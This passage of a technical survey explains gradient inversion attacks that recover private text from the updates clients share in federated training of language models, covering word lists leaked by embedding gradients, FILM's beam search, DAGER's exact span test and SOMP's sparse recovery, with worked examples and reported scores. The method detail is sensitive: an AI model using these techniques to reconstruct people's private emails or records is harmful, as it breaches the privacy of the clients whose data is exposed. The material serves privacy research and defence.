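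Some 2026 work uses the gradient in one way to find words and in another to order them. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) identifies the tokens from the embedding layer's gradient and then, as *AEGIS* (2026) describes it, orders them by aligning partial gradients. *TIGER* still has trouble with order when it attacks encoders. On single passages of 256 tokens, it scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L, so it found most of the words but put many in the wrong places. *TIGER* proposes the remedy LAMP introduced in 2022, which uses a language model to rearrange the recovered tokens and fill in missing ones.

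## Listing the words in a batch and assembling sentences

Gradient matching finds words by trial and error, but when a client trains its embedding table, the table's gradient often reveals them directly. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses only the rows for tokens in the text. The other rows don't affect the loss, so their gradients are zero. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that the rows with non-zero gradients therefore show which words the batch contained.

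The gradient of token v's row, E_v, is the sum of the gradients at every position where v occurs:

∂L/∂E_v = Σ ∂L/∂xᵢ, over all positions i that hold token v

Here xᵢ is the vector that enters the model at position i. Suppose a classifier with two numbers per embedding trains on "the cat chases the mouse":

| Token | Positions | Row of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 and 4 | (0.3, −0.1) + (0.1, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.1) |
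| cat | 2 | (−0.2, 0.5) |
| chases | 3 | (0.1, 0.3) |
| mouse | 5 | (0.6, −0.4) |
| dog | none | (0, 0) |

Each token has its own row in the embedding gradient no matter how many sentences are in the batch, so a larger batch only makes the list of tokens longer. In a linear layer, by contrast, averaging over the batch mixes the inputs together. The server can also recover the list under FedAvg if the client uses plain gradient descent, because a row whose gradient is zero at every local step never changes. Image classifiers have no equivalent leak because they don't have separate weights for each possible pixel value.

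GPT-2 and BERT also have a table of position vectors, with one row per position. The non-zero rows of its gradient extend as far as the longest text in the batch, so the attacker learns that length. In the gradient of the word table, the size of each row indicates how often that word occurs. In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) estimated word frequencies with over 99% accuracy on models whose output layer has a bias. Their full attack uses a malicious server, but this step works on an unaltered model.

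### What an unordered list gives away

Zhu and colleagues called this leak "shallow" because the words come in no particular order. "The cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" produce the same list. Even an attacker who knows that "the" occurs twice could arrange these five words in 60 ways. A batch pools the words of all its sentences, so the attacker also has to work out which words came from the same sentence.

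An unordered list of words can still be sensitive. Melis and colleagues used such lists to test whether a particular text was in the training data. If a batch's list contained every word of the text, the attacker guessed that the text was there. On Yelp reviews of health services, this test identified every review that was present. Its precision (the share of positive guesses that were right) was 92% for batches of 32 reviews and 62% for batches of 512, because a long list also contains the words of many absent reviews.

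They also inferred the specialty of the doctor under review, although the shared model was trained only to predict the review's score. The attacker had similar reviews labelled by specialty and used them to train a simple classifier on word lists. The classifier identified batches about a given specialty almost perfectly. Words such as "pregnancy" and "ultrasound" pointed to obstetricians, and "acne" and "mole" to dermatologists. The test favoured the attacker because there were only two participants and half of the target's batches were devoted entirely to that specialty.

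### Models that share one table for input and output

A model that predicts the next token also needs an output table, with a vector for each token it might predict. Many models use the same table for input and output, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. This arrangement is common in small models, including those meant to run on phones, according to *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026).

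Tying the input and output embeddings complicates the leak because every output row has a non-zero gradient. At each position, a token's row receives the model's final hidden vector h multiplied by the output error, which is the token's predicted probability, minus one if it is the correct token. This gradient is non-zero because the predicted probability is never exactly zero. A tied table adds the output gradient to the input gradient, so the non-zero rows cover the whole vocabulary instead of only the words in the batch.

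Tokens that appear in the text still tend to have larger gradient rows. An absent token with a probability of 0.00001 receives a gradient of 0.00001h, while a correct token with a probability of 0.1 receives −0.9h. Fowl and colleagues separated the two groups on GPT-2 with a simple cutoff on row size and reached 93.1% accuracy for a batch of 13,824 tokens. Shrikanth and colleagues did less well on the same model with a different method. Their list of roughly 4,000 tokens included 875 of the 906 present, but about four in five entries were wrong. On Pythia, a model with separate tables, they found 866 of 921 tokens with no false entries. The missing tokens probably appeared only at the end of a text, where the model has to predict them but never uses them as input.

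The output layer can also reveal which words a user typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted the next-word model from Google's Gboard app. The model has tied embeddings and a dictionary of 9,502 words. They checked the sign of the gradient for each word's output bias, which is usually negative for words the user typed and positive for all others. The same test reveals an image's label. When they trained the model on "learning online is not so private", exactly six entries were negative, one for each word. The test worked about equally well after one pass over the data and after hundreds. Names and slang outside the dictionary appeared only as an "unknown" marker.

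### How FILM builds a sentence

Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, introduced FILM, which turns the word list into sentences. The attacker is honest-but-curious and sees one client's gradient and the current model. The attack has three stages:

1. Read the word list from the embedding gradient and the maximum length from the position gradient.
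2. Build a sentence from left to right by beam search, using only words on the list.
3. Rearrange the result to make it more plausible to the model.

The beam search works as in GRAB, but it ranks partial sentences by how likely the model finds them, not by gradient distance. It starts from listed words that begin with a capital letter, keeps the best k versions at each step and stops at 40 words. The score is

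log P(x) − ρ · (number of repeated word pairs in x)

where P(x) is the probability of partial sentence x and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search tends to go round in circles, because the list doesn't show how often each word was used. Penalising repeated pairs worked about as well as telling the attacker the true frequencies. Gupta and colleagues found that a k of about 32 gave the best balance between quality and computation.

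FILM takes these probabilities from the model under attack, which the client and server already share, so the tokeniser matches by definition. LAMP needed a separate language model with a matching tokeniser.

A left-to-right search can't go back and correct an early mistake. In the paper's illustration, it returns "The mouse chases the cat" when the original had the cat chasing the mouse. The third stage tries to repair such errors. It spends 200 steps cutting the sentence into phrases and shuffling them, then 200 more swapping, deleting or inserting single tokens. At each step it keeps the version with the lowest value of

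S(x) = exp( −(1/n) log P(x) ) + β · ‖∇L(x)‖

The first term is the perplexity of the n-token candidate, and the second is the size of the gradient the candidate would produce. Both should be low for a sentence the model has already trained on, since training lowers the sentence's loss and shrinks its gradient. Gupta and colleagues checked this with five training sentences and found that randomly swapping, deleting or inserting a token usually raised both terms. A β of 1 worked best.

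Neither term compares the candidate with the gradient that the client sent. FILM uses that gradient only to find the word list and the maximum length, and all its information about word order comes from the model.

To recover more than one sentence, the attacker repeats the search with a penalty on word pairs from earlier outputs. The penalty makes the outputs differ but doesn't ensure that each corresponds to a different original sentence.

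### Tests on Wikipedia and Enron emails

Gupta and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on emails from the energy company Enron. They kept sentences of fewer than 40 tokens that contained at least one name and that GPT-2 could already predict fairly well. The last condition favours an attack that relies on the model's predictions.

They describe recovery at a batch size of one as near-perfect, and FILM did return some single sentences word for word. But this describes the best of 20 tests. The averages in their appendix are lower:

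| Batch size | WikiText-103: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | Named entities | Enron: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 / 44 / 54 | 28% | 73 / 45 / 61 | 34% |
| 16 | 38 / 16 / 27 | 26% | 41 / 20 / 31 | 40% |
| 128 | 37 / 14 / 29 | 28% | 37 / 19 / 29 | 38% |

The table gives the share of named entities, such as people, organisations and places, that FILM recovered perfectly. Each score is for one recovered sentence per batch. This probably explains why the scores hardly fall as the batch grows from 16 to 128 sentences, since a larger batch contains more originals that the recovered sentence might resemble.

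TAG did much worse than FILM on batches. On single Wikipedia sentences, its ROUGE-1 was also lower, at 39 against FILM's 74, but it recovered 43% of the named entities, compared with FILM's 25%. A more fluent reconstruction can evidently contain fewer of the details that matter for privacy.

The word list in these tests contained every word in the batch and no others. This is puzzling, because the paper describes picking out the non-zero rows, which on GPT-2 with tied embeddings would return the whole vocabulary. The experiments may have kept the input and output gradients separate, which a client sending updates for a tied table would not do. If so, the results are somewhat optimistic for GPT-2 but would still apply to models with separate tables.

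Repeating the search recovered parts of more sentences, but most of the outputs were poor. For batches of 16 Wikipedia sentences, the results were:

| Searches | Originals partly recovered | Outputs that were good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 19% | 28% |
| 100 | 34% | 7% |

After 100 searches, the attacker has parts of about five of the 16 sentences, mixed in with some 93 poor outputs. Gupta and colleagues left open how an attacker would pick out the good ones. The standard for success was also low, since a sentence can exceed the required ROUGE-L score of 25 with the right general structure but the wrong facts.

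### Why further training makes the attack stronger

Training usually makes gradient matching less effective on images, but it makes FILM more effective. As the model trains on private sentences, it partly memorises them and assigns them higher probabilities. FILM's beam search uses those probabilities to put the words back in order.

Gupta and colleagues tested how training affected FILM's recovery of a sentence about a short-tail stingray that forages for food "both at night and during the day". Before any private training, FILM returned a jumble that repeated "night" and "day". It recovered most of the sentence after 20,000 training steps and all of it after 40,000. Across the Wikipedia tests, the average ROUGE-L at a batch size of one was 41 with the original pre-trained GPT-2 and 53 after further training. A model that started from random weights was harder to attack, even after 80,000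 steps. The effect did not require an unusual amount of training, since the researchers stopped before the models overfitted. Results were similar with training sets of 5,000 and 200,000 sentences.

The gain depends on whether the model has seen the sentence before. In the main set-up, 90,000 steps on batches of 16 would amount to about seven passes over 200,000 sentences. Hospitals that join every round might come close to this. A phone that takes part only once sends a gradient computed on text that is new to the model, so the weaker results from models not trained on the private text are a better guide to that case. Shrikanth and colleagues tested FILM under such conditions, using pre-trained models and gradients averaged over several clients, and it recovered no sentence exactly.

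With FedAvg, a client's model can also memorise the client's text during a single round. After listing the typed words, Suliman and Leith used the client's returned model to repeatedly pick the most likely next word from the list. Their reconstructions improved as local training went from 50 passes to 1,000, far more than clients normally make. For FedSGD, they multiplied the client's change to the weights to imitate a larger step, and sometimes obtained good reconstructions. But their test sentences were only four words long, so there were few possible word orders.

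### Details that the model invents

A language model can complete a sentence fluently whether or not it has the facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that an open model gave three different wrong dates on three attempts, even though the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. FILM has the same weakness, as its best outputs from 20 batches at each size show:

| Text and batch size | Original | FILM's version |
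|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 16 | A storm forms near Manzanillo on August 22 and moves northwest | It forms on September 22, with no port named, and moves in several directions |
| Wikipedia, 128 | A remastered game will come out on November 4, 2016 | The game is already out, with a PC version on November 18, 2014 |
| Enron, 16 | Andrew Fastow's partnerships cost the company $35 million | They cost $35 million "in stock and other financial assets" |
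| Enron, 128 | The same sentence | They cost "more than $1 billion" |

An attacker with an accurate word list could trust that each token in a reconstructed sentence occurred somewhere in the batch, because the search uses only tokens from the list. "September" must therefore have come from a different sentence. But the attacker couldn't be sure that the tokens belonged together, because a list from 128 sentences probably contains enough months, years and numbers to build almost any date or sum.

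The topic of a recovered sentence is more reliable than its details. Both versions of the Enron sentence are right that the company ousted Fastow, its chief financial officer, during a securities investigation. An attacker who saw only the larger batch's version would learn this but overestimate the loss nearly thirtyfold, and nothing in the wording would reveal the error. Even the correct part might come from text the model memorized in earlier rounds, in which case it might not describe the current batch.

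Errors can also follow accurate text. In another test, FILM correctly reproduced text about a swimmer who represented Puerto Rico in the 400 metres freestyle, but then wrongly placed the event at a wrestling championship. A reader who recognised the first part as true might well believe the rest.

An attacker can reduce this problem by checking candidates against the update. Suliman and Leith ranked each sentence by how much its perplexity fell between the model the server sent and the one the client returned, because a sentence that is merely good English should be about equally likely under both. Shrikanth and colleagues applied a stricter check. They computed the gradient that a candidate would contribute to the row of each of its tokens, and estimated how strongly it was present in the observed gradient. If the sentence was in the batch, the estimates for its tokens should agree. In their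 standard test on short film reviews, all 100 sentences that the check accepted were exactly right, but on 96-token passages of email, a third of the accepted texts were wrong.

Gupta and colleagues tested pruning and DP-SGD as defences. They also proposed freezing the embedding table, so the update no longer includes the gradients that reveal which words are in the batch. An attacker can still look for the tokens in other layers' gradients. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) infers a word list from the gradients of small add-on layers, and the span test in *DAGER* uses the gradients of the attention layers.

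## Exact text recovery by testing tokens against the gradient

*DAGER* showed that the gradients of the attention layers are enough to recover whole batches of text word for word and in the right order. The attack tests each token in the vocabulary against the client's gradient. It does not try to reproduce that gradient, and it uses no language model. The finite vocabulary makes this testing possible, although it hinders gradient matching.

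### Earlier exact attacks

Dividing an attention layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns only a blend of a text's tokens. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, found a way round this for a single example. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the vectors entering the first attention layer. The layer multiplies Z by the weight matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get its queries, keys and values, and the chain rule gives

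Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Z = ∂L/∂W_Q · W_Qᵀ + ∂L/∂W_K · W_Kᵀ + ∂L/∂W_V · W_Vᵀ

The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side, because the server has the weights and the client sends their gradients. If the attacker also knew ∂L/∂Z, the gradient at the layer's input, they could find Z by solving a system of linear equations. Z has b vectors of d numbers each, so the system has b · d unknowns and d² equations, and its solution is normally unique if b is smaller than d. Lu and colleagues noticed that the gradients of some transformers include ∂L/∂Z. When a model learns its position vectors and adds one to each embedding, a small change to a position vector changes the layer's input by the same amount, so the gradient of the position vectors is ∂L/∂Z itself.

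Lu and colleagues tested the method on vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat them much like tokens. The reconstructions were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. They say the attack also applies to language, but the exact solution has strict requirements. The position vectors must feed straight into the attention layer, with no normalisation step before it and no residual connection that lets the input bypass it, and BERT and GPT-2 have both. The gradient must also come from one example, because the position gradients in a batch add up and solving the equations then gives a single unrecognisable picture. A client can block the exact solution by using fixed position vectors or withholding their gradient.

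*SPEAR* recovers batches by exploiting the rank of the gradient, which is the number of independent directions among its columns. A linear layer's weight gradient is a sum with one term per example, and each term adds at most one direction, so a batch of b examples gives a gradient of rank at most b. In a wide layer the rank is normally exactly b, so the attacker can determine the batch size from it.

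The low rank also greatly reduces the number of unknowns. Standard linear algebra splits the gradient into two thin matrices that determine the inputs, except for an unknown b × b matrix that describes how they are mixed. For 20 colour photographs of 720 by 720 pixels, this leaves 400 unknowns instead of about 31 million.

*SPEAR* finds the table using the zeros that ReLU units leave in the output gradient. It draws b − 1 of the layer's outputs at random. If exactly one photograph left all of them switched off, the equations for those outputs normally determine that photograph's column of the table up to scale, and the bias gradient supplies the scale. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 draws on average, and each extra photograph roughly doubles the number. In one fairly narrow network, the share of batches recovered fell from 99% at 20 photographs to 63% at 24, because more batches exceeded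 the limit of two billion draws. With gradient matching to guess which outputs were switched off, the attack also worked on batches of 100, recovering six out of ten exactly.

This method does not apply to transformers, because they have no ReLU directly after the query, key and value layers. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, note that the improved version, *SPEAR++*, also depends on the zeros that ReLU produces. An attacker trying to recover text does not need these zeros, because the model's embedding table contains every possible token vector.

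### What the query gradient spans

Suppose a batch contains b tokens in total, across all its texts and without padding. The model's width is d, meaning that each token's vector has d numbers. Stack the vectors that enter the first attention layer as the rows of Z, so that Z has b rows and d columns. The queries are Q = ZW_Q, and the identity for linear layers gives

∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

The client sends the d × d matrix on the left, and the attacker sees neither matrix on the right. The columns of Zᵀ are the token embeddings in the batch. Each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of those embeddings, because the gradient is Zᵀ multiplied by another matrix. The gradient's columns therefore lie in the span of the embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

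The attacker needs the reverse to hold as well, so that every embedding in the batch lies in the span of the gradient's columns. It does if ∂L/∂Q has full rank, which means that no token's output gradient is a combination of the other tokens' output gradients. Multiplying Zᵀ by such a matrix loses no directions, so the gradient has the same rank as Z. Its columns then span a space that lies inside the span of the embeddings and has the same dimension, and the two must be identical:

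span of the columns of ∂L/∂W_Q = span of the token embeddings in the batch

This is useful only if b is less than d. Otherwise the embeddings can span the whole d-dimensional space, which includes every vector in the vocabulary.

*DAGER* treats full rank as a mild assumption, but the assumption can fail for particular tokens. When the loss doesn't depend on a token's query, that token's row of ∂L/∂Q is zero and its embedding drops out of the sum. *TIGER* points out that this happens to the last input token when a decoder is trained to predict the next token. The model makes no scored prediction at that position, and no later position attends to it, so the gradient contains no information about that token. A decoder's first position also has a query gradient of zero, because it can attend only to itself whatever its query is. But the first token's embedding still appears in the key and value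 gradients, which have the same form as the query gradient.

A small example shows how the test works. Take a model of width 3 and a batch of two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If their output gradients are (1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 2), the client sends this query gradient:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

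Neither embedding appears as a column. But in every column the third number is the sum of the first two, so all three columns lie in the plane of vectors (p, q, r) for which p + q = r. The attacker can take candidates from the vocabulary and measure each one's distance from this plane, which is |p + q − r| / √3.

| Candidate | Distance from the plane | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | Passes, and is in the batch |
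| (1, 1, 0) | 2/√3, about 1.15 | Fails, and is not in the batch |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0 | Passes, but is not in the batch |

The last candidate passes falsely because it happens to be the sum of the two real embeddings.

A stricter test is possible if the layer has a bias. Bouros and Liavas point out that dividing each column of the weight gradient by the matching bias gradient gives a mixture of the inputs in proportions that add up to one. In the example, the bias gradients are 2, 1 and 3, so the columns become (½, ½, 1), (2, −1, 1) and (⅓, ⅔, 1). Their third number is always 1, which rules out (1, 1, 2). Bouros and Liavas use this property on images, where the span can only narrow down a search by gradient matching. They found that this substantially improved the pictures in some settings.

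### Why wrong tokens rarely pass

In the example, a candidate has to meet only one condition, p + q − r = 0. In general, it has to meet d − b conditions. GPT-2 has a width of 768, so a batch of 391 tokens gives 377 conditions. *DAGER* proves that a random vector has zero probability of lying in the span whenever b is less than d.

Rounding error puts even a correct embedding slightly outside the span, so in the first attention layer the attack accepts a token if its embedding is less than 0.00001 from the span. A random vector would be much further away. On average, its squared distance from the span is (d − b)/d times its squared length. In the GPT-2 example, the distance would typically be about 70% of the vector's length, and about 10% even with 760 tokens in the batch.

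The embeddings in a vocabulary are not random, however, and some wrong tokens do pass. In a test on 32 texts with 391 tokens in total, the first layer left just under 300 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens as possible opening words, although there were only 32 correct ones. Many of the others were probably words from later in the texts. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so vectors from different positions are related. Suppose "the" occurs at positions 1 and 4, and "cat" occurs at position 4 of another text. If we ignore a normalisation step, then

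("the" at 1) − ("the" at 4) + ("cat" at 4) = ("cat" at 1)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of vectors in the batch, so "cat" passes the test for an opening word even if no text begins with it.

### From tokens to whole texts in a decoder

The full attack uses the gradients of the first two attention layers:

1. Find the span of the first layer's query gradient with a singular value decomposition, which lists the matrix's directions in order of strength. Drop the directions so weak that they are probably rounding errors.
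2. For every token and every position, compute the vector that would enter the first layer. Keep the tokens whose vectors pass the span test.
3. Find the span of the second layer's query gradient in the same way.
4. Combine the remaining tokens into texts, run these through the first transformer block, and test the resulting vectors against the second layer's span.

Step 2 gives a list of possible tokens for each position, and the last position with any tokens left gives the length of the longest text. The attacker doesn't need to know the labels or the lengths of the texts. The attack takes less computation than gradient matching because it only runs candidates forward through the first block and never computes a gradient through the whole model.

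Each vector in the first layer depends only on one token and its position, so the first layer can't show which tokens belong to the same text. By the second layer, self-attention has mixed in information from the rest of the text, so the vector for "slept" after "the cat" differs from the one for "slept" after "a dog".

In a decoder, later tokens don't affect the beginning of a text, so the attacker can check the beginning first. Suppose the batch consists of "the cat slept" and "a dog barked". The first layer's gradient gives two possible tokens for each position. The attacker pairs the possible first words with the possible second words and tests "the cat", "the dog", "a cat" and "a dog" against the second layer's gradient. Only "the cat" and "a dog" pass. Extending each of these with "slept" and "barked" gives four more candidates, and again only the two real texts pass. The attack stops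 when it can't extend any text.

Because this greedy search rejects false beginnings early, it tests fewer than 10,000 candidates for 32 texts of ten tokens with 32 possible tokens at each position, compared with about 10¹⁵ complete combinations. Checking against the second layer also removes wrong tokens that passed the first layer's check. In the test with 391 tokens, it reduced the nearly 300 possible opening words to the 32 correct ones.

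LLaMA and many other recent models use rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys after the model computes them. The vectors that enter the first layer therefore contain no position information, so the attacker gets one list of tokens for the whole batch. They have to try the entire list at every step and use the second layer to identify the right token. This makes the search slower, but its running time is still polynomial in the number and length of the texts.

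### Why encoders are harder

An encoder's second-layer vectors depend on the whole text, so an attacker can't test "the cat" without also guessing everything that comes after it.

*DAGER* uses several shortcuts to make this manageable. It finds the end-of-text tokens, which reveal the texts' lengths, and recovers the texts from shortest to longest. After recovering a text, it removes that text's tokens from the lists. At each position, it keeps only the candidates closest to the span, as many as there are texts in the batch. If more than 10 million combinations remain for a given length, it tests a random 10 million of them.

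The table shows how quickly the number of combinations grows from a nine-token CoLA sentence to a twenty-token Rotten Tomatoes film review. It also gives the scores on BERT for each dataset as a whole.

| Batch size | CoLA: combinations | CoLA: ROUGE-1 / 2 | Rotten Tomatoes: combinations | Rotten Tomatoes: ROUGE-1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 / 100 | 1 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 512 | 100 / 100 | 1 million | 98.1 / 96.5 |
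| 4 | 262,144 | 94.0 / 89.9 | 1 trillion | 66.8 / 50.1 |
| 8 | 134 million | 67.8 / 48.8 | 10¹⁸ | 37.1 / 11.4 |

A single text needs no search, because only one token remains at each position. For batches of several texts, recovery stays nearly perfect while the attack can test every combination of tokens, but gets worse once it can test only a sample of them. Recovering a hundred batches of eight reviews took 195 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about six minutes for a hundred single reviews.

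These scores are still higher than LAMP's in every case. On batches of eight CoLA sentences, LAMP scored 52.9 on ROUGE-1 and 13.1 on ROUGE-2. The gap is larger for word pairs (ROUGE-2), as expected, because the second-layer check covers a whole text in its exact order.

Encoders with rotary position embeddings are harder still to attack, because the span test reveals which tokens are in a batch but not their order. *TIGER* estimates that two 16-token texts would have about 1.3 × 10³⁵ possible arrangements, too many to search for the original texts.

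### Results on GPT-2 and LLaMA

The tests on decoders used LAMP's three datasets and the same kind of classification task. Each score is an average over 100 batches.

GPT-2 was much harder than BERT for the older attacks. On single CoLA sentences, TAG scored 7.0 on ROUGE-1 and LAMP scored 73.3. With eight sentences per batch, LAMP fell to 8.9. The span test recovered every sentence exactly at both batch sizes. For the sentence "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night", LAMP returned "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". The span test was also faster, taking 3.5 hours to attack 100 batches of eight film reviews, compared with about 10 for TAG and 67 for LAMP.

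The next table gives ROUGE-1 scores for larger batches on GPT-2 (width 768) and LLaMA-2 7B (width 4,096).

| Dataset | Model | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| CoLA | LLaMA-2 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 | GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| SST-2 | LLaMA-2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
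| Rotten Tomatoes | LLaMA-2 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

Where ROUGE-1 was close to 100, ROUGE-2 was usually within a point of it, so the word order was also right. The exception was GPT-2 on SST-2, where ROUGE-2 was between 86 and 95 even for perfect reconstructions, because some texts in that dataset are a single word and the scoring software gives them a ROUGE-2 of zero.

GPT-2's scores stay near 100 as the batch grows, then collapse. The batch size at which this happens differs by dataset because the limit is on the total number of tokens. If CoLA sentences average ten tokens, a batch of 64 has 640 tokens, which is under GPT-2's width of 768, while a batch of 128 has 1,280, which is over it. The film reviews in Rotten Tomatoes are about twice as long, so a batch of 64 is far over the limit.

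Once the number of tokens reaches the width, the gradient can have full rank, and then every vector in the vocabulary passes the test. To recover some text anyway, the attack discards the 20 weakest directions and tests candidates against the rest. This raised the score on CoLA batches of 128 from 0 to 30.3. On Rotten Tomatoes, it raised the score from 93.9 to 98.0 for batches of 32, some of which were close to the limit, but recovered almost nothing from batches of 64.

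A single long text counts against the same limit as many short ones. The attack recovered all 512 tokens of a truncated European Court of Human Rights case on GPT-2, whereas LAMP scored 10.1 on ROUGE-1.

The amount of training made little difference to the attack. On Rotten Tomatoes batches of 32, it scored 98.0 on GPT-2 before fine-tuning and 96.4 after two epochs. FILM does better when the model has memorised the client's text, and TAG does worse as training shrinks the gradient. The span test depends on neither memorisation nor gradient size, because memorisation doesn't change which vectors span the gradient, and shrinking every entry by the same factor doesn't change the span. The attack also scored above 99 on batches of 32 with the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, despite its larger vocabulary of 128,256 tokens to test.

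The attack recovered text less completely in a later test on another model. *TIGER*, by a group that overlaps with *DAGER*'s, ran it on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The attack scored 93.7 on ROUGE-1 for single passages and 85.8 for batches of eight. Eight such passages contain only 128 tokens, so the model's width can't explain the missing text. The distance threshold for the second layer may be part of the reason. The original setting of 0.001 discarded correct tokens on Gemma, and the researchers had to relax it to 0.1. Recovery is exact in theory, but in practice an attacker needs thresholds that suit the model. They don't have the private text to tune these on, but they could use gradients computed from their own text.

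### Why wider models leak more

Deng and colleagues had suggested, based on gradient matching results, that smaller models might be safer. For the span test, model width matters because the gradient has room for d independent directions, and a batch of b tokens fills at most b of them. The attacker uses the remaining d − b directions to reject wrong tokens. A wider model leaves more of these directions for the same batch, so the attacker can handle more text before the test stops working.

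The effect of width is visible within the GPT-2 family. On batches of 64 film reviews, the attack scored 44.1 on ROUGE-1 against GPT-2 Large, which has a width of 1,280, and 2.8 against the standard GPT-2. If the reviews average 20 tokens, a batch contains about 1,280 tokens, so some batches would fall just under GPT-2 Large's limit and others just over it.

The following table shows how many texts of equal length would fit under the limit for several models.

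| Model | Width | Texts of 20 tokens | Texts of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 38 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 63 | 2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 | 204 | 7 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 8,192 | 409 | 15 |

*DAGER* states that practical language models almost always meet the requirement that b be less than d. That is reasonable for short messages and film reviews, but a hospital or law firm training LLaMA-2 7B on long documents could exceed the limit with eight of them, even if it had taken no precautions against the attack.

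Attacking a wide model also takes longer. A batch of 128 film reviews took about five hours on LLaMA-2, while batches on GPT-2 never took much more than eight minutes. The delay would matter to an attacker trying to read every update in a large federation, but it would hardly deter one interested in a particular client.

When a client trains only low-rank adapters, the adapter's rank replaces the width d as the relevant limit. Under FedAvg, the attack also depends on the weights changing little between local steps. Even a little random noise gives the gradient full rank, however few tokens the batch contains. The continuous search in *TIGER* is less affected by such noise, and *SOMP* targets batches with so many tokens that the span test becomes unreliable.

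## Large batches and imprecise gradients

The span test fails if a batch has too many tokens for the model's width, or if rounding or added noise pushes the true embeddings slightly outside the span.

In the small example of the span test, two tokens produced gradient columns (1, 1, 2), (2, −1, 1) and (1, 2, 3), which all lie in one plane. A third token would normally add a direction outside that plane, so the columns would span all of three-dimensional space and every candidate in the vocabulary would pass the test. A small error has the same effect, because the columns no longer share a plane if the last number arrives as 3.1 instead of 3.

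A small error in the gradient leaves the attacker more usable information than an oversized batch does. Two directions remain strong and the third is very weak, so the attacker can drop the weak one and recover a slightly tilted plane. The true embeddings lie just off this plane, but far enough to fail a test with a tolerance of 0.00001. *SOMP* (March 2026) addresses large batches, and *TIGER* (June 2026) addresses imprecise gradients.

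### SOMP: a gradient as a mixture of sentences

Under FedSGD, the client's gradient is the average of the gradients of its B texts. Suppose an attacker computes the gradient of each text in a list of plausible candidates. If the list includes the true texts, the attacker can build the observed average from just B of these gradients, giving all the others a coefficient of zero. Finding the few non-zero coefficients is called sparse recovery. It can work even when the span test fails, because a full-rank query gradient on GPT-2 still has about 590,000 separate entries to compare.

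The attack has three stages:

1. Rank the vocabulary and keep a pool of likely tokens, from 960 for a single text to 3,200 for batches of 16 or more.
2. Assemble candidate sentences from the pool by beam search, using the second layer's gradient and a language model's judgement of fluency. Penalties on repetition keep the candidates varied.
3. Merge near-duplicates, compute each remaining candidate's gradient, and select the candidates that best explain the total.

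The first stage ranks tokens using the heads of the attention layer, each of which has its own slice of the query weights. A token ranks higher if it fits the gradient slices of several heads about equally well. But a GPT-2 head has only 64 dimensions, and a gradient from more than 64 tokens will normally span all of them. With a large batch, the fit to each head therefore probably separates few tokens, which leaves most of the selection to the later stages.

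The third stage uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard greedy method. Suppose the batch contains texts X and Y, whose gradients are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so the client sends their average, (1.5, 0.5, 0). The beam search has also produced Z, a false text similar to X. At each step the attack scores every candidate gradient g against the residual r, the part of the observed gradient that it has not yet explained:

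score = |g · r| / ‖g‖

| Candidate | Gradient | Score at step 1 | Score at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (in the batch) | (2, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 0 |
| Y (in the batch) | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Z (not in the batch) | (2, 0, 1) | 1.34 | 0 |

The attack selects X in the first step. The best fit uses 0.75 of X and leaves a residual of (0, 0.5, 0). In the second step, the attack selects Y and refits both coefficients together, which gives 0.5 each and a residual of zero. X's coefficient was too high in the first step because its gradient overlaps with Y's. Z matched almost as well as X at first, but it did not match the residual left after the attack subtracted X.

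The full attack adds a small penalty on large coefficients. It stops after B selections, or earlier if the residual is almost zero. The texts' labels are unknown, so the attack computes every candidate's gradient with the same arbitrary label. In a two-class task, a wrong label only reverses and rescales a text's gradient, which doesn't affect the score.

Greedy selection never removes a text once it has chosen it, and it can't choose a text that the beam search missed. The second problem seems to matter a lot. On batches of eight long film reviews, widening the beam from 2 to 12 raised ROUGE-L from 37.1 to 79.3. (*ARES* (2026) also uses sparse recovery, but to reconstruct each input from a few basic patterns, and it requires a malicious server.)

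### What SOMP recovered

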